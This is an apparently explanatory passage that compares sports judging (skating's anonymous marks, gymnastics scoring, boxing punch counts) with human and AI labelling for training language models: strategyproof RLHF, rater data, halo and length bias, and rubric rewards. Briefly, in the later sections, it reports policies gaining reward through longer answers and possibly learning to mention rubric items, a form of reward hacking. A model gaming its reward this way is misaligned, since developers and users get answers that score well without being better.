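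*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically. In its model, each labeller has a personal reward function, which is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length or formality. Labellers compare pairs of answers, and each can label honestly or as if their weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can ever get a policy that scores higher on their own reward function by labelling dishonestly, whatever the others do.

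Two existing methods for combining the preferences of different labellers fail this test. With one of them, a single dishonest labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

Full protection can greatly reduce the reward, however. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof treats the training problem as an election and applies a well-known theorem about voting. Under that theorem, if voters can have any preferences, a strategyproof rule must either always obey one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and both can be terrible for everyone else.

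As with Moulin's theorem, restricting the problem makes a better result possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeller's choices with the Bradley–Terry model. These are the "MLEs", or maximum likelihood estimates.
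2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate, since nobody's choices reveal their weights exactly.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights, allowing for every combination of plausible values.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

This median is taken over people instead of over the labels for one item, so the labellers don't need to have judged the same pairs. That avoids the main practical obstacle to trimming, but the developer must know who gave each label and have enough labels from each person to estimate that person's weights.

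The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can shift the median and give people some reason to lie. The upper limit on what someone can gain by lying shrinks as each person labels more pairs, roughly halving with four times as many, provided the extra pairs cover the possible answers equally well.

The method also gives up some reward, because the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose three labellers give length the weights 0.1, 0.1 and −1.0, and answers can range from −1 (very short) to 1 (very long). The median weight is 0.1, so the policy writes very long answers, and the labellers' average reward is −0.27. Using the average weight, −0.27, would lead to very short answers and an average reward of 0.27. But it would also give the first two labellers a reason to exaggerate. If each claimed a weight of 0.6, the average would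 become positive and the policy would write very long answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the loss shrinks as the number of labellers grows, as long as each also provides enough labels. One term in their upper bound on the loss grows with the number of labellers, so if that number doubles, each person must provide about four times as many labels to keep the term from growing. The result also depends on the median weight being close to the average in a large group. If a group always has two mild supporters of long answers for every strong opponent, the median stays at 0.1 and the loss remains, however large the group becomes.

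The analysis is theoretical and assumes that every labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Reward models based on language models are far more complicated, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Their results show what can be lost by protecting against dishonest labellers, but they do not yet give developers a method to use on a large language model.

### Labellers who want their own answer to count

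A labeller may care more about having influence than about the policy. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies this case over repeated rounds of training. In each round, labellers state the probability that one answer is better than another, and each wants as much weight as possible in the combined estimate.

A median no longer encourages honesty here. If the system adopts only the middle report, each labeller wants that report to be theirs. Suppose a labeller believes the probability is 0.4 but expects everyone else to report 0.7. A report of 0.4 would be ignored, while a report of 0.7 would have the same chance of being chosen as the others. Hao and Duan prove that everyone can settle on the same report, which can be any number, whatever the labellers believe. This does not contradict Moulin's theorem, which assumes that voters care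 about the outcome and not about whose vote produced it.

Paid experts are probably closer to this model than to the previous one. They may have little interest in how a client's AI model behaves, but they want to stay on the project. Choosing raters by how close their scores are to the median would therefore encourage the same conformity as judging them by agreement.

Hao and Duan propose weighting labellers by accuracy instead. After each round, the system finds out which answer customers actually preferred and updates each labeller's weight:

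new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the difference between the labeller's stated probability and the result, which is 1 or 0. α controls how quickly weights change. Labellers do best under this rule by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, but 0.30 from exaggerating to 1.0. Over time, the combined estimate becomes nearly as accurate as the best single labeller's. In simulations with artificial preferences, the rule gave more weight to more accurate labellers and performed much better than a plain mean or a median.

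The rule works only if the developer later learns which answer was better, and customers may not judge this reliably for expert work. Someone asking for tax advice usually can't tell whether it is correct, and may prefer the more confident of two answers even when it is wrong. The rule would then give the most weight to the raters who best predict that preference, and less to an expert who notices the mistake. For such questions, a developer could instead base the weights on test items with known answers, such as the pair of contracts described earlier.

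## Anonymous marks, public marks and who appoints the judges

For fourteen seasons, from 2002/03 to 2015/16, figure skating hid which judge gave which mark at its main events. This kept outsiders from checking individual judges for bias in the usual way. Developers face a similar choice about whether to record, and whether to publish, who gave each expert label.

### The 2002 scandal and the secret marks

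At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five of the nine judges placed a Russian pair first, enough to win under majority rule, although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge said her federation had pressured her into the vote trade described earlier, then retracted the claim. Both pairs eventually received gold medals. Four years earlier, a judge had secretly taped a Ukrainian colleague saying in advance how he would rank the skaters.

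In response, the ISU stopped publishing who gave which mark and had a computer randomly choose whose marks would count. It also enlarged the panels. Under the new points system, marks from nine of the 12 judges counted, and Sportcal explains that dropping the highest and lowest left seven.

The draw makes collusion less reliable. Suppose some judges have agreed to support one skater, everyone else opposes that skater, and a simple majority decides. Five colluders always win on a fixed panel of nine. If a computer randomly picks nine of 12 judges, the same five win only 16% of the time, six win half the time, and eight are needed to guarantee a win.

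But drawing judges at random also adds luck. Zitzewitz reports that judges' totals for the same performance had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points between 2003 and 2009. Dropping three of 12 judges at random would typically move a plain average by about 0.7 points, though part of that shift cancels out if the same judges are dropped for every skater. The statistician John Emerson found that the silver and bronze medallists in pairs at the 2006 World Championships would have swapped places if every judge's marks had counted.

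Emerson could do this calculation because the score sheets, though anonymous, still listed the judges in a fixed order. In 2010, the ISU began shuffling the order. Zitzewitz sees no plausible purpose for the shuffling except to hide cases where the draw had changed a result.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

The case for anonymous marks resembles the case for a secret ballot. A judge who trades a vote has to convince the partner that he or she voted as promised. If marks are anonymous, the judge can accept the favour and then mark honestly, so the partner has less reason to trust the promise. Anonymity also makes it harder for a federation to punish a judge for marking its skaters too low. But it can't hide every broken promise. If the judge promised a first place and all nine marks are low, the partner knows the judge broke the promise.

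The argument against anonymity is that it also stops athletes, journalists and researchers from detecting bias. The ISU promised to monitor judges itself, but Zitzewitz argues that interested parties can more easily influence a monitor that has no competitors. The ISU also removed judges' names from score sheets it had already published, including those from the 2002 Olympics. Those events were over, so removing the names could not disrupt any deal, but it did make the old marks harder to study. The American federation opposed anonymity and kept publishing named marks at its own national competitions.

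### Measuring bias without names

Instead of comparing judges with each other, Zitzewitz compared each skater's scores at events where a compatriot was on the panel with the same skater's scores at events where none was. The ISU hid who gave each mark, but not who was on the panel. It often left out judges' countries too, but Zitzewitz could usually find them in records of other events. The regression was

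score = (b × compatriot on the panel) + skater's usual level + leniency of the round + error

The compatriot term is 1 or 0, and b is the total advantage of having a compatriot on the panel, including the compatriot judge's favouritism and any help from the other judges, such as traded votes.

The method assumes that skaters do not perform better when a compatriot is judging. They might, for example, if compatriots judge more often at events close to home, so Zitzewitz also adjusted for location. Under the points system, a compatriot on the panel made no detectable difference to the difficulty of a skater's programme or to deductions for obvious faults such as falls. It raised only the marks that depend on judges' opinions, which supports the assumption.

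| Period | Events | Advantage of a compatriot on the panel (standard error) | Relative to the spread between skaters | Relative to the spread between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named marks, old system | 16 | 0.053 (0.043) | 0.043 | 0.151 |
| Anonymous marks, old system | 23 | 0.064 (0.035) | 0.052 | 0.178 |
| Anonymous marks, points system | 107 | 0.612 (0.215) | 0.051 | 0.137 |

The first two estimates are on a 12-point scale, and the third is in points on totals that averaged about 59.

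The advantage rose by about 20%, or 0.011 points, after the marks became anonymous, but the rise is far from significant. The standard errors for the two periods imply a standard error of about 0.055 for the difference, so the data are compatible with the advantage disappearing or tripling. Under the points system, the advantage was larger or smaller than before the scandal depending on which spread it is compared with.

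Other changes make the comparison even harder. The average panel grew from 8.4 to 11.1 judges, which should have reduced each judge's influence. Zitzewitz argues that a rise despite larger panels counts against secrecy. The random draw started in the same season as anonymity, so nobody can separate their effects. The scandal may also have made judges more careful for a while. Braeunig notes that larger panels also make it more likely that an athlete has a compatriot among the judges. In skating, the share of athletes with one rose from 53% to 69%.

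The study found no sign that secrecy reduced bias, but it can't show that secrecy increased it. Some of this uncertainty comes from the secrecy itself. With named marks, 20 to 25 performances are enough to detect the average compatriot judge's favouritism. The panel-level method measures a smaller effect, and 2,976 performances from before the scandal were not enough to establish it.

Secrecy also hid the best measure of whether the reform had worked, which was the share of the compatriot advantage that came from the other judges' marks. Before the scandal, that share was about 70 to 75%. If anonymity had stopped vote trading but encouraged favouritism, the share might have fallen while the total advantage stayed the same. Zitzewitz could look for such a change only indirectly. If only the compatriot were still biased, panels with a compatriot should more often have had a single unusually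 high mark, but there was no clear sign of this. Skaters also still gained when a compatriot was judging a different discipline at the same event, by 0.09 points on the judges' combined marks, compared with 0.39 for a compatriot on their own panel.

The ISU had planned a better test. According to Sportcal, it intended to keep named marks and count every judge's marks at the Junior Grand Prix and some other competitions, to compare the two procedures. In Zitzewitz's data, the advantage on the judges' combined marks was only 0.17 points at junior events, against 0.67 at major championships and 1.11 at senior Grand Prix events. If the ISU carried out its plan, named marks could partly explain the smaller advantage at junior events. But junior events also attract less attention and matter less to federations, and Zitzewitz treats all of them as anonymous.

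### The return to named marks

In 2014, the United States, Greece and Russia proposed that the ISU end anonymity. A majority supported the proposal, but Around the Rings' *ISU upholds election changes* (2021) reports that it was rejected. A list on a fan forum, Golden Skate's *55th ISU Congress*, shows 30 countries against anonymity and 24 in favour of it or abstaining.

In June 2016, the International Skating Union's members voted to end judges' anonymity from the next season. KSL's *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union* reports that they wanted more transparency, while the outgoing president, Ottavio Cinquanta, feared that the collusion of 2002 would return. The random draw is no longer used either.

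The published code behind a BuzzFeed News investigation, *home country preference analysis* (2018), soon used the new records, matching lists of officials with score sheets to identify who gave each mark. BuzzFeed News (2018) reported that judges gave skaters from their own country an extra 3.4 points across 17 competitions between October 2016 and December 2017, and an extra 3.9 at the 2018 Olympics. By then, the Dutch federation had asked the ISU to define national bias more precisely and act against it, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Edge*.

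Publishing the judges' names did not end the favouritism. Akabas analysed the 2026 Olympics for the sports business outlet Sportico and found that 30 of 36 judges in the short programmes scored their own country's skaters more favourably than other judges did. The average difference was 1.93 points in the short programmes and 3.34 in the long ones.

These figures can't show whether bias rose or fell after 2016, because nobody could calculate them for the years when marks were anonymous. Zitzewitz's method could help, since it works whether or not each mark is linked to a judge's name.

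Publication has not always been complete since 2016, either. Voorhaar, who studied the marks as a personal project, had to discard the seasons before 2016/17 because the ISU had shuffled the judges, and noted that the ISU stopped listing judges' countries in 2019/20. The ISU now lists them again. Its *Junior Ice Dance*, an official sheet from the 2026/27 season, gives each judge's number, name and country.

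Zitzewitz proposed going further and publishing all the marks as a single dataset. Someone enforcing a deal between judges needs only one score sheet and will take the trouble to read it. An outside researcher needs thousands, so a convenient format helps researchers much more than colluding judges.

### Who chooses the judges

A federation can also influence marks by choosing who gives them. Zitzewitz found that ski jumping's international body tended to choose the least biased judges for events like the Olympics, while skating's national federations chose the most biased. At the 2002 Olympics, ski-jumping judges showed almost no favouritism towards jumpers from their own countries, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*.

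However, central appointment doesn't eliminate favouritism. Krumer and colleagues found clear favouritism in ski jumping in later seasons. Freeski halfpipe judges also favoured compatriots before the sport introduced trimming. The international ski federation's council appoints these judges on a committee's advice, and Krumer and colleagues note that the federation's rules require them to be fair regardless of nationality. Skating and ski jumping differ in many ways besides appointment, so the contrast between them is suggestive at most.

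The organisers of a skating event have traditionally chosen which countries supply judges, and each country's federation has then picked the judges. National federations still picked judges for the 2026 Olympics. Skate Canada, for example, used a selection committee and required candidates to be Canadian citizens and members in good standing.

The ISU's conflict-of-interest rules work mainly through self-reporting. ISU's *Conflicts of Interest* tells officials to avoid any situation that others could reasonably see as a conflict, to disclose personal interests promptly, and to stay out of decisions that involve personal or family gain. They must not do undue favours for their own federation. Each judge decides whether a conflict might exist, and asks the vice president for figure skating if in doubt. These rules can catch a judge who coaches a competitor, but they do less about a judge who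 hopes their federation will nominate them again, because the nomination system itself creates that conflict.

The ISU is now taking more control of appointments. Besides introducing its data-based rankings, it appointed Emilie Billow, a former member of one of its technical committees, as the first Head of Officials for figure skating in July 2026. The post covers training, evaluating and appointing officials (ISU, 2026). This weakens the federations' power over judges' careers, but it also creates the kind of internal monitor that Zitzewitz warned about. An office that trains and appoints judges may be reluctant to conclude that it trained or chose them badly. Outsiders can at least check its work, because judges' names are now published with their marks.

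### Who chooses the raters

Labelling companies are in much the same position as national federations. They recruit the experts, decide who works on which project, and often report on the quality of the work. They want the developer to renew their contract, rather than a particular skater to win. If the developer measures quality by agreement between raters, the company has a reason to send raters who agree with each other, whether or not they are right. A developer can reduce this influence by choosing raters at random from the company's pool for a small set of test items and having someone outside the company assess the results.

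Individual experts can have a stake as well. A doctor who consults for a drug company may rate answers about its products, and an engineer may compare a former employer's model with a rival's. Hiding whose model wrote an answer removes one opportunity for favouritism, but it also prevents raters from recognising and reporting a conflict. The developer can instead ask raters beforehand to list their employers, clients and investments, and then not assign them related items. Unlike the ISU's rule, this does not depend on raters recognising their own conflicts.

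Vote trading is less of a worry, because most raters don't know each other and have nothing to exchange. Bribery is a more realistic risk where votes affect a public ranking of AI models. The argument for secrecy has some force there, because a company that can't see individual votes can't check whether a rater it bribed voted as agreed.

### What datasets record about raters

Public preference datasets differ in what they reveal about raters. Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons include the chosen and rejected answers but don't identify who chose. Several people rated each answer in NVIDIA's 2024 dataset, HelpSteer2, but its main files contain only combined scores. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) gives each of its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, a pseudonymous number that links their ratings to a survey of their background and views.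 These participants are members of the public, however, not hired experts.

Documentation standards mostly describe the raters as a group. A 2024 extension to Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, added fields for the labelling platform, the raters' demographics and the number of labels per item. A developer could fill in every field and still publish data that doesn't show which labels came from the same person.

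The next table shows what an outsider can check in each kind of release.

| What the dataset contains | Disagreement over an item | Each rater's severity and consistency | Whether a preference follows raters' backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined score per item | No | No | No |
| Separate labels without rater numbers | Yes | No | No |
| Separate labels with persistent rater numbers | Yes | Yes, if raters share items | No |
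| The same, plus raters' broad backgrounds | Yes | Yes, if raters share items | Yes, if the groups are large enough |

Separate labels without rater numbers are less useful than they look. Suppose 50 raters each compare 100 pairs of equally good answers, one formal and one plain, and the formal answers win 60% of the time. Every rater might lean slightly towards formal answers, or ten might always choose them while the other 40 have no preference. If the company assigned the pairs at random, the labels look the same in both cases, even with five labels for every pair. Rater numbers would let the developer identify the ten and ask them why they always choose formal answers, whereas a developer without them might rewrite the instructions for all 50.

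Rater numbers also show how far to trust the 60%. If the 5,000 labels were independent, its standard error would be 0.7 percentage points. But if ten raters account for the whole preference, another 50 raters from the same pool might include six or fourteen such people. Allowing for this variation raises the standard error to 2.9 points.

The numbers must also link all the marks one person gives to an item. When skating first hid the judges' names, its score sheets no longer showed which technical and artistic marks came from the same judge, so nobody could test whether a judge's opinion of one had influenced the other. Shuffling the raters separately for each criterion removes the same information from a dataset.

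A developer who can't publish rater numbers could still describe each batch's raters in general terms, for example by reporting that a fifth of the raters in one batch were surgeons and that another batch had none. If both batches include some of the same answers, researchers could use a version of Zitzewitz's method to compare the scores those answers received in each batch. This would be much less precise than comparing individual raters.

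### Protecting raters' privacy

Sports judges are public officials who mark public performances, whereas raters usually work in private, and their labels can reveal their opinions on politics, religion or sex. Replacing a rater's name with a number gives only limited protection, because a file that describes the rater as a paediatric heart surgeon in Norway who works on Sunday nights can identify them almost as well as a name. Each additional label increases the risk by revealing more about the rater. Experts are easier to identify than members of the public because fewer people share their qualifications.

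Developers can reduce the risk and still keep most of the checks. They can identify raters by random numbers that change with each dataset, publish the week of each label instead of the exact time, and describe a background only if, say, at least ten raters share it. But changing the numbers prevents anyone from following a rater over several years, and broad background categories can hide a preference that only heart surgeons have. Researchers who need more detail could work with the full records under a confidentiality agreement, or send their code to the company and receive only the results.

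Persistent numbers weaken the protection against bribery. A rater who wants to prove how they voted can agree with a buyer in advance on an unusual series of choices, which the buyer can then look for in the published data. Publishing the data several months late, or releasing only a random sample of each rater's labels, makes such deals less attractive.

These concerns don't justify deleting the numbers from the company's own records. In TASTE, Baig and colleagues could discover how heavily the labels depended on one researcher only because they knew who had given each score. The company can let the people who check the labels see raters' identities but hide them from the team whose model is being compared, since that team might press for the removal of raters who prefer a rival's answers.

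## Separate marks for difficulty, execution and presentation

A judge who gives one overall mark doesn't have to say which quality earned it, so nobody can tell which part of the mark a bias has changed. Figure skating and gymnastics have responded by dividing the mark into parts. Developers of reward models now do something similar with rubrics, lists of separate criteria that they combine into a score. Dividing the mark helps only if judges assess each part independently. If an overall impression or one striking quality influences all the marks, this is called the halo effect.

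### From one jump to a skating score

Under the old 6.0 system, each judge gave a whole programme two marks, one technical and one for presentation. In *Judging by the Rules?*, Lom (2024) interviewed an official who helped design the replacement. The official recalled that after the 2002 scandal, the International Olympic Committee told the ISU to find a better way of measuring its athletes or leave the Games.

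In the new system, a technical panel of three identifies each jump, spin or step sequence and its level of difficulty, and a published table gives its base value. Up to nine judges then grade the execution of each element from −5 to +5. According to ISU's *Figure Skating Judging System*, each point raises or lowers the element's value by 10% of its base value in singles and pairs.

A triple Lutz by the Australian junior Hana Bath, from ISU's *Judges Details per Skater Junior Women Free Skating* (2026), shows the steps:

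1. The base value of a triple Lutz is 5.90.
2. The jump came late enough in the programme to earn a 10% bonus, which raised the base value to 6.49.
3. The judges gave it 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The trimmed mean, without the 4 and the 2, is 3.
4. Three grades at 10% of the original 5.90 add 1.77.
5. The jump earned 6.49 + 1.77 = 8.26 points.

If she had fallen and every judge had given −5, the jump would have earned 3.54, with another point deducted from her total.

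The ISU limits which grades judges can give. Its *Communication No. 2788* (2026), the guidance for the 2026/27 season, lists six merits of a jump, such as great height and length, an effortless look and a match with the music. Judges add one grade for each merit, up to five, and then subtract grades for errors. Some errors also limit the starting grade. A jump landed on two feet can start no higher than +2 and loses three or four grades, so even one with all six merits finishes at −1 or below.

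The judges also mark the whole programme from 0.25 to 10 on three components. Composition is the design of the programme, presentation is how expressively and musically the skater performs it, and skating skills are control, flow and speed. There were five components until 2022. Lom reports that the ISU reduced the number because the components had too many criteria, which were often unclear. At the 2026 World Championships, Ilia Malinin's component marks of 9.36, 9.79 and 9.39 added up to 28.54. Multiplied by a fixed factor of 3.33, they were worth 95.04 points, compared with 123.07 for his elements.

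### Gymnastics without a perfect 10

Gymnastics had its own scandal at the 2004 Olympics. A routine's difficulty then set its start value, up to a maximum of 10, and judges deducted points for faults. In the men's all-around final, officials gave Yang Tae-young of South Korea a start value of 9.9 on the parallel bars instead of the correct 10. He finished third, 0.049 points behind the winner, Paul Hamm of the United States.

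Since 2006, gymnasts have received two scores. One group of judges adds up the difficulty of the hardest elements, with extra credit for meeting certain requirements and linking elements. This score has no upper limit. Another group starts at 10 and deducts for faults in execution. In the uneven bars final at the 2008 Olympics, He Kexin of China and Nastia Liukin of the United States each scored 7.7 for difficulty and 9.025 for execution, a total of 16.725.

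Separate marks make an error like the one in 2004 easier to find, because reviewers can check the difficulty score against the video without rejudging execution. However, the execution judges can still notice how hard the routine is.

### Whether judges keep the marks apart

In *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score*, Morgan and Rotthoff (2014) found that gymnasts who attempted harder routines at the 2009 World Championships received higher execution marks, even though different judges marked difficulty and execution. They call this difficulty bias.

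Better gymnasts attempt harder routines and also make fewer mistakes, so difficulty and execution scores could rise together without any bias. But harder elements give gymnasts more chances to make mistakes, which pushes execution scores down. The observed relationship combines both effects with any bias, and Morgan and Rotthoff acknowledge that they are hard to separate. Their result is good evidence that the two scores rise together, but weaker evidence that judges are the cause. An experiment could settle this by showing judges the same clean element in an easy routine and in a hard one.

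In skating, the component marks are so similar that they barely work as separate marks. ISU's *Judges Details per Skater Men Free Skating* (2026) gives every judge's marks at the 2026 World Championships. Among the top twenty free skates, the panel's marks ranged from 6.64 to 9.79, but each skater's three marks differed by only 0.24 on average and never by more than 0.47. The marks for composition and skating skills had a correlation of 0.97. One judge gave Nika Egadze of Georgia 0.25 for composition, 7.00 for presentation and 7.25 for skating skills, which was the biggest gap in any judge's marks for one skater and probably a typing error.

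A judge's marks for different components may correlate simply because skaters who are good at one are good at the others. A better test is to subtract the panel's mark from each judge's, which removes whatever the judges agree on about a skater. In this event, when any of the nine judges liked a skater's composition more than the panel did, that judge also tended to prefer the same skater's skating skills. The correlation between the two differences averaged about 0.5 and ranged from 0.07 to 0.75 across judges. Severity can't explain this, because a judge who is equally strict with everyone produces no correlation. A halo effect can explain it, and so can favouritism towards particular skaters.

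Some of the similarity comes from the rules. After one fall or other serious error, no component can score above 9.50, and after two or more, none can score above 8.75. Judges have to reflect such errors in all three marks, although a fall is weak evidence of how well the programme was designed.

According to Slater's *ISU tightens GOE rules and refines judging criteria*, judges must separate the components more clearly in the 2026/27 season and should no longer give nearly identical marks across components to a programme with strong choreography and weaker skating. The ISU's communication gives each component its own criteria but does not state this instruction explicitly. Skate Ontario (2023) had already told judges that the move to three components would help them differentiate, and U.S. Figure Skating's *2025–26 Judging Reminders* (2025) told them to evaluate each one independently. Given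 how close the marks still were in March 2026, another reminder seems unlikely to change much.

### Halo in human and AI ratings

Ratings of language models show similar patterns. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, raters marked answers separately for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities, but the helpfulness and correctness marks had a correlation of about 0.94. Some of this correlation is reasonable because an incorrect answer is rarely helpful, but a reward model trained on both marks learns little more than it would from one.

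Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found more direct evidence of a halo effect. They had language models write answers in more or less assertive styles, then asked crowdworkers to mark specific kinds of error. Assertiveness distorted how often the crowdworkers reported factual errors, even though they were asked about those errors separately. The crowdworkers were not specialists, who might have done better on subjects they knew well.

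For AI judges, the most thorough test is in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026). Twelve models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on five criteria, for a total of up to 1,000 points, and most of the models also marked 1,400 English essays. On the Brazilian essays, the strictest model gave 219 fewer points on average than the most lenient. On the English essays, the gap was 15 to 33% of the scale, whereas two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

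Developers usually check how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores, which would not reveal this. On the Brazilian essays, all twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. The differences matter if developers mix judges or upgrade one halfway through. Replacing one version of Claude Sonnet with the next lowered the average score by 133 points.

To measure halo, Sunkavalli first removed what a statistical model could predict from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each criterion. The correlation between what remained on different criteria is the halo. The first comparison suggested that AI judges had slightly more of it than trained people, but the two groups had marked different essays on different criteria. When both marked the same English essays on the same criteria, the result reversed:

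| Essay set | AI judges, median halo | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, because the measure depends heavily on who else is in the analysis. The same human raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 on it when the analysis included only people. The study does offer a practical remedy, which is to have a model mark each criterion in a separate request instead of all five together. When six of the cheaper models did this, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. Separate requests cost more, but they let an AI judge mark each criterion without access to its earlier marks, which a skating judge cannot do.

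### Long answers

The closest equivalent of difficulty bias in preference labels is a preference for long or elaborate answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two unnamed models. When they added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, length had by far the largest effect of the style features they tested. Controlling for style moved some models several places in the rankings.

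AI judges can be swayed just as easily. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked one model to answer the same questions concisely or at length. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% against the model's normal answers, while the long ones had a win rate of 64.3%.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that longer answers accounted for much of the increase in reward during training. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, the policy still achieved most of the improvement from ordinary training, as measured by an AI judge.

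A developer can correct for length in the same way as for position, by adding c × (length of A − length of B) to the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model, where c measures the advantage of each extra unit of length. The policy then trains on the scores alone, without this term. The correction assumes that length has no value of its own. That assumption is safe for position, but a longer answer may be better because it mentions a drug interaction that a shorter one leaves out. If the reward model cannot recognise that content directly, the correction will remove part of the credit for it. Morgan and Rotthoff faced the same problem because good gymnasts choose hard routines, just as good answers often contain more. Raters could help by comparing answers of equal length, or an answer with a padded version of itself.

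### What athletes do with a published code

With a detailed code, athletes know exactly what earns points. This makes judging more predictable, but it also encourages athletes to collect points in ways the rule-makers did not want.

The bonus for late jumps is the clearest case in skating. Jumping on tired legs is harder, so the points system originally added 10% to the base value of every jump in the second half of a programme. At the 2018 Olympics, Alina Zagitova put all seven jumping passes of her free programme in the second half, and she won gold by 1.31 points. Many viewers thought the programme was lopsided, but it followed the rules. From the next season, the ISU limited the bonus to the last jumping pass of the short programme and the last three of the free programme.

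Skaters have adapted again. Among the top twenty men's free skates at the 2026 World Championships, 54% of the jumping passes with a bonus were combinations or sequences, which have higher base values, compared with 31% of the others. Some skaters may have been making up for combinations they missed earlier. In December 2025, according to ISU's *Judges Details per Skater Men Free Skating* (2025), Malinin put three combinations in the bonus places and earned an extra 4.87 points. Three of his four solo quadruple jumps would have earned at most 3.50 there. The limit has therefore kept the distortion small without removing the incentive.

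The values of the jumps also encourage skaters to attempt harder ones. Lom gives base values of 4.20 for a triple toe loop and 9.50 for a quadruple. When Kévin Aymoz fell on the quadruple at the 2026 World Championships, he still received 4.75 points for it, or 3.75 after the deduction for the fall. A skater who can land an ordinary triple every time would gain on average from trying the quadruple even if it succeeded only 8% of the time. For a skater whose triple earns a grade of +3, the figure is 30%. The calculation leaves out jumps that are short of rotation and the effect of falls on the component marks, so the real thresholds are higher.

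Gymnastics has a stronger version of this incentive, because the difficulty score has no limit and the execution score stops at 10. A gymnast who scores 9.0 for execution can gain at most one point by performing more cleanly. At the 2012 Olympics, a vault with two and a half twists was worth 6.5 and the same vault with two twists was worth 5.8. All three Americans who vaulted in the women's team final chose the harder one. Judges deduct 1.0 for a fall. If nothing else differed, a gymnast who never fell on the easier vault would still average a higher score with the harder one, provided she fell on fewer than 70% of attempts. The federation reduced the gap between the vaults to 0.5 in 2013 and 0.4 in 2017, which lowered that threshold to 40%.

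The federation has also limited difficulty in other ways. In 2009, it reduced the number of elements that count in a woman's routine from ten to eight. In 2019, it gave a new beam dismount by Simone Biles a lower value than she and many others thought it deserved, partly because it did not want other gymnasts to risk injury trying it. An element's value therefore reflects both its difficulty and what the federation wants to encourage.

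Amateur boxing went furthest in replacing judgment with counting, but eventually abandoned the approach. At the 1988 Olympics, the American Roy Jones Jr. lost the light-middleweight final to a South Korean, although one count credited him with 86 punches to his opponent's 32. From the 1992 Games, five judges each pressed a button whenever a boxer landed a clean punch, and the punch scored if at least three pressed within one second. A light tap counted as much as a heavy blow. Judges could not press fast enough to record every punch in a quick combination, and punches to the body were harder to see.

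Boxers responded by throwing single, clearly visible punches to the head from a distance, and those in the lead often spent the rest of the bout avoiding contact. Critics complained that the sport had come to resemble fencing. In 2013, the international federation replaced the count with an overall judgment of each round, in which the winner gets 10 points and the loser 9 or fewer. Judges now consider the quality of the punches and who controlled the round. The change removed the incentive to land light punches and then avoid contact, but it also restored officials' discretion. An independent inquiry later found that officials had manipulated bouts at the 2016 Olympics.

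### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric for a language model works much like a code of points. The largest public example written by experts is HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, such as advising the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total.

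In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubrics for training. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer, and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An AI judge then marked the policy's answers, and the reward was

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to call an ambulance. An answer that misses only the important criterion gets 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. One that misses only the essential criterion gets 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. The second answer could lead to a death, but it scores only 0.10 lower. Points for lesser criteria can make up for a fatal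 omission, much as a quadruple jump can still earn points after a fall. Developers can prevent this with a rule like skating's limits on marks after serious errors, for example by capping the reward at 0.3 when an answer misses an essential criterion.

Rubrics improved results on HealthBench by up to 31% in relative terms, compared with asking an AI judge for one overall rating. The best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score, instead of combining separate marks with the formula. This makes halo effects possible again, so the gain seems to come from telling the judge what to look for, not from adding up separate marks.

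Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, compared checklists with existing reward models, a comparison closer to preference labels. They turned each instruction into a checklist, used an AI judge and small computer programs to score answers against it, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five tests, including gains of 6 points on a test of following instructions and 3 points in win rate on a test of general questions. These gains are useful but modest, and a language model wrote the checklists instead of experts.

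*RubricHub* (2026) describes about 110,000 such rubrics, all machine-generated. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with them scored 69.3 on HealthBench, higher than the much larger GPT-5. But HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, and the model may have learned to mention everything that a typical rubric lists. Having doctors compare the two models' answers without a checklist would better show whether the advice had improved.

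### How policies exploit a rubric

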